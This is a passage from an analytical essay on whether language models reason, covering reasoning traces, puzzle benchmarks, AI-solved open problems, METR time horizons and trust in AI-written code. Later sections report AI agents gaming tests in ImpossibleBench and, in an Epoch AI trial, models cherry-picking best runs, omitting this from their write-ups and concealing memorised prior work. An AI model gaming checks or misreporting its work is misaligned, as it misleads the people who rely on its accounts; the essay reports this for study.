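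| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces did better than the others, although none of their correct paths came with a valid trace. So they didn't need meaningful intermediate steps to find correct paths.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. For the model trained on mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct paths came with a valid trace. They argue that this figure would be 100% if traces reliably predicted answers. That standard seems too strict, because a single wrong step makes a long trace invalid, and that step may involve a part of the maze that doesn't matter to the path.

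Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more accurate but its traces less valid, which is more troubling for anyone who wants traces to be explanations. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded the random-walls model for correct paths, its success rate rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid traces among its successes fell from 81% to 43%. The other model's traces remained about 98% valid, so rewarding answers doesn't always have this effect.

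Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. This can happen because the network does internal computation at every token it writes, and later tokens can use the results. More tokens therefore let it do more computation in parallel. But a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer, so dots can't replace written values in a long serial calculation. The extra computation might also explain why the swapped traces worked, though the maze experiments don't establish this.

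These results show that a trace can help even when it doesn't make sense, but not that sensible traces help only by being long. The models with swapped traces were never trained on working that matched the maze, so they couldn't have learned to use it. Models trained on matching traces may have learned to.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the leading models. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory ran the maze experiments, compares traces to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that its model "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought for a famous geometry problem. OpenAI had instead released a summary that two experts had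 rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check whether such a summary justifies the answer, but they can't tell from it what the model did.

Everyone Pavlus interviewed, on both sides, accepted that these models produce accurate and important results, and that failures of small open models may not carry over to the best ones. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. That seems right when the reward depends only on the answer. A faithful trace would then be a side effect, most likely on problems the model can't solve without writing down real intermediate results.

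### The "Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known attack on written reasoning is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a spare peg. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

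The models had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks and, with enough disks, solved nothing. As the puzzles approached this point, the models also wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help.

Critics suggested that the models ran out of space or made a slip somewhere in a very long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer the point about space convincingly, since with 8 disks the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. Slips are harder to rule out. A system that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, will solve the 5-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle almost never. Giving the system the algorithm wouldn't help if it already knew the algorithm.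 Shojaee and colleagues reply that one model still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a network can slip without randomness.

Slips can't explain the results on another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. It could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so models may not have seen many in training. Their explanation is the sceptic's interpolation argument, which fits this result well.

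*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs, and they note that the models were already failing at three. Bubeck calls Apple's results wrong, blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Even if that is true, the earlier models' traces could look like careful reasoning on puzzles the models couldn't solve.

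### Writing a program instead of a list of moves

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises an objection that concerns code directly. It describes a small test in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The list itself would have 32,767 moves. Such a function works like this:

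```
to move n disks from A to C, with B as the spare:
    if n is 0, stop
    move n - 1 disks from A to B, with C as the spare
    print "move disk n from A to C"
    move n - 1 disks from B to C, with A as the spare
```

The function calls itself on smaller and smaller stacks until no disks are left. Unlike a list of 32,767 moves, it contains the reason the puzzle has a solution for any number of disks, which is that anyone who can move n − 1 disks can also move n. A person who understood the puzzle would much rather write the function, and would probably make a mistake writing the list.

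But this function is also a standard example in programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce it without working out why it is correct. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when explaining why they didn't allow tools. They compare a model with tools to Searle's Chinese room, and to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The student comparison is unfair to a model that writes the program itself, since a student who wrote the integration software would deserve more credit than one who only ran it. Still, the models in Reid and Vempala's study were also better at writing famous algorithms than at carrying them out.

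A changed puzzle would be a better test of understanding than either the list or the function. Suppose disk 1 is the smallest and disk 4 may never rest on the middle peg. With four disks, the new rule makes no difference, because disk 4 goes straight from the first peg to the third. With five disks, the usual solution breaks the rule, because the four smaller disks have to wait on the middle peg while disk 5 moves. An agent can still solve the puzzle by stopping disk 5 on the middle peg on its way, but this takes 47 moves instead of 31. The agent could find the number 47 by using a computer to search every arrangement. Explaining why the rule matters for five disks but not for four would be much better evidence that it understood the puzzle.

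### Traces in code generation

Traces for ordinary programming tasks look like a careful programmer's notes. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (Halim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified the steps in 1,150 traces that five open models wrote for 230 Python tasks. It identified 15 kinds of step in four phases: gathering requirements, planning, writing code and reviewing it. In the most common pattern, the model restates the task, notes its constraints, recalls facts about the language, compares approaches, writes the code, considers unusual inputs, and declares that the code does what the user asked.

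These labels describe what a step looks like, and the step may still be wrong. In one example labeled as recalling knowledge, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote that the method "popitem" removes the least frequently used item from a kind of Python dictionary. It actually removes the item added last.

Halim and colleagues found that a trace made little difference for the three models that could work with or without one. The largest solved 30.9% of the tasks with a trace and 30.0% without, while the smallest did slightly worse with one. Many of the tasks depended on code elsewhere in the project, which the models couldn't see and could not have worked out by reasoning. Correct programs were slightly more common when the trace included tests, and slightly less common when the model noted that the request was ambiguous. Neither step necessarily caused the difference, since a vague request is both harder to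 satisfy and more likely to be called ambiguous.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by having one model write the plan and another write the program. When GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans, the programs' pass rate was 7.5% higher than when a model with 7 billion weights wrote them, although both models used the same template. A poor plan could be worse than no plan, and simply telling a model to think step by step often lowered its accuracy.

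Jin and colleagues describe the value of a plan as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the right program:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the request, C is the plan, Y is the correct program, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If the request leaves four equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A plan that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so it supplies 1 bit. For the shop owner's script, a plan might do this by specifying that two rows with the same name and postcode are one customer only if their dates of birth also match. Jin and colleagues use test results as a stand-in for this quantity.

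The measure captures how useful a plan is, not how much it explains. A plan that contained the finished program would remove all the uncertainty without explaining anything. Even so, the experiment shows that the content of a plan can greatly affect the code that follows, unlike the content of the swapped traces in the maze experiments. The difference may arise because GPT-5-Mini's plans gave the weaker models information they couldn't have produced themselves. So better reasoning can lead to better programs, but part of the benefit may come from a stronger model having already solved the problem.

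### People misreport their reasons too

People also give unfaithful reports of why they made a choice, so such reports alone don't show that a system doesn't reason. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

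Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes it, rather than by observing the actual cause. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 seems to come from a similar stock of plausible explanations. Such explanations are accurate only if the real process happens to be an ordinary one.

The comparison is limited because the shoppers were making a quick judgment rather than working through steps. A person doing long multiplication on paper needs the digits they have written, so an account that follows those digits is likely to be accurate. Millière and Buckner point out that each step on a human scratchpad is a key part of the input to the next, which isn't necessarily true of a model's trace. The difference is one of degree, since people also write notes they never use, and models sometimes need theirs.

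Whether a justification is correct doesn't depend on what led a programmer or a model to write it. A programmer might see why the final y equals the starting x through a hunch, a textbook or an hour of trial and error, and might misremember which it was, but the explanation would be just as correct.

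## What performance on unsolved problems and long tasks shows

In 2026, AI systems solved many problems in mathematics and computer science that nobody had solved before. These successes suggest a simple argument that the systems reason. A sceptic can often explain a model's right answer by saying that the model had seen that answer before, or one very like it, but this explanation fails if nobody had found the answer.

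### The argument from success

1. The system solved a problem that nobody had solved before.
2. It can't have copied the solution, and it is very unlikely to have hit on one by chance.
3. So the best explanation is that it reasoned its way to the solution.

This is an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it rained. The first two steps are often easy to establish. Even Block's table of conversations could contain the solution only if his programmers had already found it.

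The conclusion is less secure, because it depends on which other explanations are available. A computer might have checked a huge number of candidates until one worked, or a person might have steered the system towards the answer. If developers publish only their successes, the system may also be much less capable than it looks. A detailed report of a single case can answer some of these factual questions.

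### Claude's Cycles

Knuth (2026) gives such a report in *Claude's Cycles*. Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, had spent several weeks on a puzzle for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. The puzzle concerns a cube of m × m × m points, each located by three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. From any point there are three possible steps, which raise i, j or k by one. After m − 1 comes 0, so a step off one side of the cube leads to the opposite side.

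The task is to divide all these steps among three round trips, so that each trip visits every point exactly once and no two trips share a step. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 steps, so each trip has 27 steps. Knuth had solved m = 3 and wanted a rule for every larger m. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m = 4 to 16, which made it likely that solutions always exist but didn't reveal a rule.

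Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact words and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. It made 31 explorations, including these:

| Exploration | What Claude tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple formulas for which trip takes which step | None worked |
| 2 | Searching through the possibilities for size 3 | Too slow |
| 3–5 | Using a winding path, a classical pattern, as one of the trips | The remaining steps wouldn't form two more trips |
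| 15 | Sorting the points into layers | A better description of the problem, but no rule |
| 18–20 | Search programs that used the layers | Solutions for sizes 3 and 4 |
| 22–25 | Larger random searches | Still no general rule |
| 27 | Rotating one winding trip to get the other two | The trips clashed at 3(m − 1) points |
| 29 | Checking whether anything could remove the clashes | A proof that this approach couldn't work |
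| 30 | Looking again at a solution from exploration 20 | In each layer, the choice of step depended on only one coordinate |
| 31 | A short program based on that observation | It worked for sizes 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 |

A point's layer, s, is the remainder when you divide i + j + k by m. Every step raises the sum by one, so it always leads to the next layer. In Knuth's simplified version of the program, the first trip follows these rules:

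| Layer | Step |
|---|---|
| s = 0 | Raise i if j = m − 1, otherwise raise k |
| s between 0 and m − 1 | Raise k if i = m − 1, otherwise raise j |
| s = m − 1 | Raise k if i = 0, otherwise raise j |

Claude reached this point about an hour after the session began. Stappers then ran its program for every odd size from 3 to 101, and it worked each time.

### Finding a construction and knowing why it works

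Tests up to 101 don't show that the program works for 103. Knuth supplied the proof. In the first trip, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the trip finishes with one value of i before it moves on to the next. While i is 0, k increases by two each time the trip returns to layer 0, wrapping around after m − 1. For m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1 there, which is all of them. Steps of two reach every value for any odd m but only half of them for an even m, so the trip would then move on with half the points unvisited. Someone who follows this argument knows why the program works for odd sizes and fails for even ones.

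Claude's notes had already linked a similar pattern to odd sizes, but the passages Knuth quotes don't explain the link. By Hills's standard, Claude had shown that it could find a working rule but not that it understood why the rule worked. Stappers had asked only for a construction, though, so Claude may have been able to explain the rule.

Knuth's analysis also showed that Claude's tests for sizes 5 and 7 were conclusive for a rule that treats all the middle coordinates alike, which nobody could have known without his mathematics. There are 11,502 round trips through the size 3 cube, and Knuth extended each to larger sizes with a rule of this kind. Of these, 1,012 still worked for size 5, and the 996 that also worked for size 7 work for every odd size.

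For even sizes, Claude found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually couldn't write and run its search programs correctly. It had done so many times in the same session, so it didn't lack the ability. In a later session of about four hours, it made some progress but spent much of the time speeding up its search. Other people then took up the problem with other models and settled it by March 6, about a week after Knuth heard of the first result.

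| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The problem, and a solution for size 3 | Knuth |
| Solutions for sizes 4 to 16 | Stappers, by computer |
| A program for odd sizes | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tests of that program up to size 101 | Stappers |
| A proof that it always works | Knuth |
| A computer-checked version of Knuth's proof | Kim Morrison |
| A program for even sizes from 8 upwards | GPT-5.3-Codex, run by Ho Boon Suan |
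| A proof that this program always works | GPT-5.4 Pro, at Ho's request |

The last row suggests that models can explain results as well as find them. Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a rigorous proof and insight into why the method works, and it wrote a 14-page paper that Ho didn't have to edit. Knuth calls the paper "apparently flawless". A proof is closer to explanatory reasoning than a working program is, because its steps have to support the conclusion.

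### How much the search did

Knuth writes that Claude found one of hundreds of solutions "by deducing where to look". His figures give a rough idea of how much of the work that deduction was. At each point, there are six ways to assign the three steps to the three trips, so size 3 alone has 6²⁷ combinations, or about 10²¹, which is too many for blind guessing to work. But 760 of the 4,554 solutions for size 3 extend to every odd size by a rule like Claude's. Someone who had thought of describing the points by i, j and s, and of treating middle values alike, could have had a computer produce solutions for size 3 and tried to extend each one, which would have worked for about one in six.

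Most of the difficulty was in finding the right description, and a computer search could do most of the rest. Changing coordinates is a standard move in mathematics, and Claude's training data presumably included thousands of examples. But the move still had to be chosen for this problem, and the earlier formulas and searches had made no progress without it.

The explorations also built on one another. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs and threw away those that failed. Claude ran far fewer, and its final program came from a pattern in a solution it had found eleven explorations earlier. This is "search with feedback", but so is much of human problem-solving. The sceptic needs a narrower claim, perhaps that the feedback explains nearly all of Claude's success. Exact feedback helped, since a program could check within moments whether a trip visited every point, and Claude would probably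 have failed if it had been unable to run code.

Human guidance seems to explain little of the result for odd sizes. Stappers restarted Claude when random errors stopped it, which lost some earlier results, and had to keep reminding it to document its work, but Knuth mentions no mathematical hints at that stage. For even sizes, Stappers did give a hint by suggesting a solver from Google's open-source tools that could find individual solutions within seconds.

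### Hundreds of open problems

Perhaps few people had tried Knuth's puzzle, which was new and not very famous, but that objection doesn't apply to later results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly prime numbers occur, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

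A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a well-known website of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years before. A model that appears to solve such a problem may have read the solution. That can't be the case for problems as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis.

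Sceptics can more plausibly argue that the models recombine known techniques. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, written before the autumn's results, observed that even the most impressive AI contributions had so far applied known techniques and hadn't developed new theory. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. People improved on the result within weeks.

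In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. It appeared in two AI solutions that he calls deeply creative, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He also repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If recombining known techniques doesn't count as reasoning, most published mathematics doesn't either. Sceptics could still say that models interpolate, but the word would then cover work that nobody had managed to do by reasoning, and we could no longer infer much from it about what models can't do.

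Sauer was reacting to OpenAI's release of 372 results on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that 63% fully solve the problem and another 27% solve special cases. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs or their companions and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for cases that break a rule.

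The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. Willison (2026) noted, however, that when OpenAI published ten results in August, it gave the cost of each but not the number of problems the model had failed to solve. Epoch AI keeps a fixed list of open problems partly so that the total number is known.

Selection matters less to the argument from success than it would in coin tossing. If we heard only about people who had tossed ten heads in a row, we would learn nothing about their skill, because chance produces such runs. Chance doesn't produce long proofs that a computer accepts, however many attempts fail. A 9% success rate is therefore compatible with real reasoning in the successes, but the 91% failure rate should matter a lot to someone who gives a model one particular problem.

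It is harder to judge how much people guided the model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, which would leave little room for steering. But Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts that it called reasoning traces. For most of the others, outsiders can check the proof but not what led to it, so these results provide less evidence about process than Knuth's six-page story.

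Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects practical uses to follow if and when mathematicians understand the new ideas in the 372 papers. Evidently, a field can have a correct proof before anyone in it understands that proof. A model could also have a correct proof without understanding it, although it would be strange for a system to construct a long and original argument without keeping track of which steps support which.

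### Longer tasks

Open problems are a peculiar sample of intellectual work, and most programmers care more about whether an agent can finish an ordinary job. METR's time horizon measures this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, times them, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

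p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the chance that the model succeeds, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 75% chance of succeeding on a 4-hour task and a 25% chance on a 36-hour task.

On METR's original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete (their time horizon) doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November. METR had warned that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues added tasks for the November update that would take people far longer.

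Long tasks are better evidence of reasoning than short ones because mistakes accumulate, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task of 1,000 steps, a system that finishes half of such tasks must either get 99.93% of steps right or find and fix its mistakes. Agents clearly fix many of their mistakes. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a long task.

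An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, though. METR looked at how an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. The agent seems to have had the abilities needed for some tasks but not for others, even though people needed similar amounts of time for both.

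The horizon in hours is also rather uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

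The more important limit is that METR designed the tasks to need no background knowledge of a project and to have clear, automatic measures of success. METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. These failures could come from weak reasoning or from not knowing what the employer wants, which a new employee would have months to learn.

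### Remembered repairs and programs that only pass the tests

Ordinary programming tasks are a weaker test of reasoning than unsolved problems because somebody has usually done them already. In SWE-bench, a well-known test for coding agents, an agent has to fix real bugs that users reported in public software projects, and the changed code must pass a set of tests. The original fixes are public too, so a model may have seen them in training.

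Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for signs of memorization in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models a bug report but none of the project's code, and asked which file needed changing. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in SWE-bench, but no more than 53% of the time for other projects. Bug reports often mention a function or an error message that reveals the file, which would help explain the 53%. The gap between the two figures is therefore better evidence of memorization than either figure alone. But a model could remember which file a fix belongs in without remembering the fix, so we can't infer from this how many of the models' solutions were copied.

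Agents can also write programs that pass the tests without doing the task, like the one that only prints 4 and 7. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by altering tests to contradict the written request. An agent could then pass only by going against the request, and leading models of the time often did. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in its own measurements in which a model gamed the scoring, and rescores them where necessary.

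Such shortcuts are poor evidence that a model can't reason, since working out how to fool a test may take more thought than an honest attempt. But they weaken the argument that success shows reasoning, because a model can pass a test without solving the problem.

Solutions that pass tests honestly can also fall short. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, a 2026 summary of METR's research, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Naur's compiler story suggested a similar test, in which people who know a program judge whether a change fits it. Maintainers also reject many changes by human programmers, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rejection rate for human-written changes.

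### Epoch AI's trial

A trial that Epoch AI published in October avoided most of these problems by choosing a target that the models hadn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a new way of training language models after pretraining. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

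Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for this and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

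Both models nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because scores vary at random, this makes a useless method look good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also made their methods sound more original than they were.

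Newer models did better, but for a reason that doesn't support the argument from success. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memory. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but it never mentioned the method in its account of its work. Without that search, an observer might well have taken its result for a discovery. Yet even models that remembered the paper, or were given its text, didn't match the original result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

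This was one trial with one target, and most human researchers would also fail to produce a publishable method in a single attempt. The result is still hard to reconcile with the general reasoning that the mathematics might suggest. The kind of feedback may explain much of the difference. A training run takes hours and returns a noisy score, which an agent can improve by luck. In Knuth's puzzle, a program can check whether a trip visits every point, and running it again gives the same answer.

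## Whether trusting code requires that its author understood it

Anyone who receives a program from a coding agent has to decide whether to run it, usually without knowing how the agent arrived at it. People who say they trust the code may mean that they trust its author, or only that they rely on the program to work. The author's understanding may matter more in one case than in the other.

### Trust and reliance

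In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, so trust can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to help them tell the time.

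Mark Ryan applied a similar distinction to AI in 2020, arguing that we can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because they have no emotions and we can't hold them responsible for what they do. C. Thi Nguyen (2022), by contrast, thinks we can trust a thing by ceasing to question it, as a climber does with a rope. A programmer who runs an agent's code without reading it trusts the code in Nguyen's sense, though that trust may be unwise.

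On Baier's account, we can trust a human author, because we expect a colleague to warn us about the part of a program she wasn't sure of. Our attitude to a language model seems to be reliance rather than trust. We can still trust the people involved, such as the colleague who submits the model's code and the company that trained the model. So the question about models is whether we can have good reason to rely on code that nothing and nobody understood.

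### The case that reliability is enough

Nobody can check every step of a large computation such as a weather simulation, which does more arithmetic in a second than a person could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that we can still trust the results of such a process if it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. It is a form of process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

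Durán and Formanek's evidence of reliability includes formal checks, tests of how robust the results are, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) calls such evidence "reliability indicators", which are external to the algorithm. In one example, we might know exactly how an algorithm classifies suspects as criminals and still have no good reason to believe its classifications, because it is unreliable. On this view, an author's understanding of a program is at most one more indicator.

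Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has a similar history. London argues that when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations. Plausible explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. But in a large trial, patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

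Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. That is a low standard for software, because a large project may need nearly all of its parts to be right. It is also unclear which success rate should count, since an agent's average can hide large differences between tasks, as METR found. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every process belongs to many types, and each type may have a different success rate.

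### What a track record leaves out

If a program fails on a share p of all possible inputs, the chance that it passes n tests on randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a million passes we can be fairly confident that the program fails on fewer than three inputs in a million.

This is strong evidence, but only about inputs chosen in the same way. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows nothing above 2,147,483,647. If the five-line program started with x at 2,000,000,000 and y at −2,000,000,000, its third line would have to store 4,000,000,000, and in some languages the program would stop with an error. A million tests with starting numbers below 1,000 would never trigger that error, but someone who understood the program and the machine could predict it without running a test. London's medical comparison is weaker here, because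 an attacker can search for the one input that breaks a program.

Understanding also helps an author repair a program and defend its design, and Naur counted both abilities as part of having the program's theory. A reliabilist can reply that we could test these abilities too, by recording how often an agent predicts failures in altered programs and how often its repairs last. This seems right. Understanding would then matter because it makes a system reliable over a wider range of cases, and we wouldn't need to settle whether the system "really" had it.

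Being able to answer for a program is harder to reduce to a success rate. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen considers accounts that deal with opacity, such as Durán and Formanek's, and accounts that deal with agency, and argues that none fits easily with the widely held view that scientific knowledge depends on networks of trust between people. Programmers face a version of this problem. A colleague who submits an agent's code can answer for her decision to use it and for how she tested it, but may be unable to say why a particular line is there.

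### "Architectures of Error"

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) takes a position between these two, arguing that the causes of an author's mistakes should determine how we check the author's work. An architecture of error is the set of causes, built into a person or a model, that produces their characteristic failures. People and models may write the same faulty line for different reasons, and the paper compares the two along four dimensions.

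| Dimension | Causes in people | Causes in models | What to do about model-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code makes sense as a whole | Misunderstandings, bad reasoning, lapses of memory or attention | Statistical patterns without a causal model of the program | Check the logic strictly, even if the syntax is perfect |
| Security | Ignorance, optimism, deadlines, malice | Insecure patterns in the training data, and attacks missing from it | Look for copied weaknesses and expect blindness to new threats |
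| Limits of knowledge | Limited memory, poor communication, old habits | A limited context window (the text a model can process at once) and poor generalisation | Trust it less on large projects and unfamiliar problems |
| Control and debugging | Fatigue, experience, personal preferences | Random variation, and no traceable path to a mistake | Run tests repeatedly and keep records of prompts and model versions |

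These causes can combine. If a project is too long for the context window, the model may lose access to an early decision and write a function that looks fine by itself but contradicts the rest of the code. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of levels of abstraction to describe how a limit at the level of the model's design appears as nonsense at the level of the program's meaning.

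The paper draws on Dennett for the claim that models have competence without comprehension, and on the pragmatist Nicholas Rescher for the advice to judge methods by how well they work. Because models lack intentions and understanding, Chacón Sartori assigns responsibility for their code to the people who check, approve and integrate it. That responsibility is harder to divide when, for example, someone has poisoned the training data and an engineer then misses the resulting weakness.

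Chacón Sartori anticipates the objection that people also match patterns, and replies that human minds have more ways to adapt and correct themselves. Chacón Sartori also responds to the objection that AI changes too quickly for such a framework, arguing that particular errors will change but the four dimensions will probably last. That seems fair for the dimensions, but much of the advice depends on the paper's claims about what models can't do.

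### What models can't do, tested against 2026

The paper's central claim here is that a model, lacking awareness, can't recognise its own failures unless a human defines them. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out for itself what should be true of a piece of code, for instance that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. It then searches for inputs that break the rule, and it has found real bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. People checked its reports extensively by hand, so we can't tell from the discoveries alone how often it was wrong.

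Logic bugs are a harder case because they break unwritten rules about how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them and reports that the simplest worked best.

These examples mostly concern other authors' mistakes, but Claude also proved that one of its own approaches to Knuth's puzzle couldn't work. In Epoch AI's trial, Claude Fable 5 seems to have recognised the problem with its repeated training runs without reporting it properly. That may be worse than not noticing the problem, for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's account of its work.

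Chacón Sartori's main programming example is a system that hands out tasks to many workers at once. The paper reports critical failures on it by leading models of the time. Such systems are prone to race conditions, faults that appear only when two processes act in an unlucky order. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, so models can now find and repair at least some such faults.

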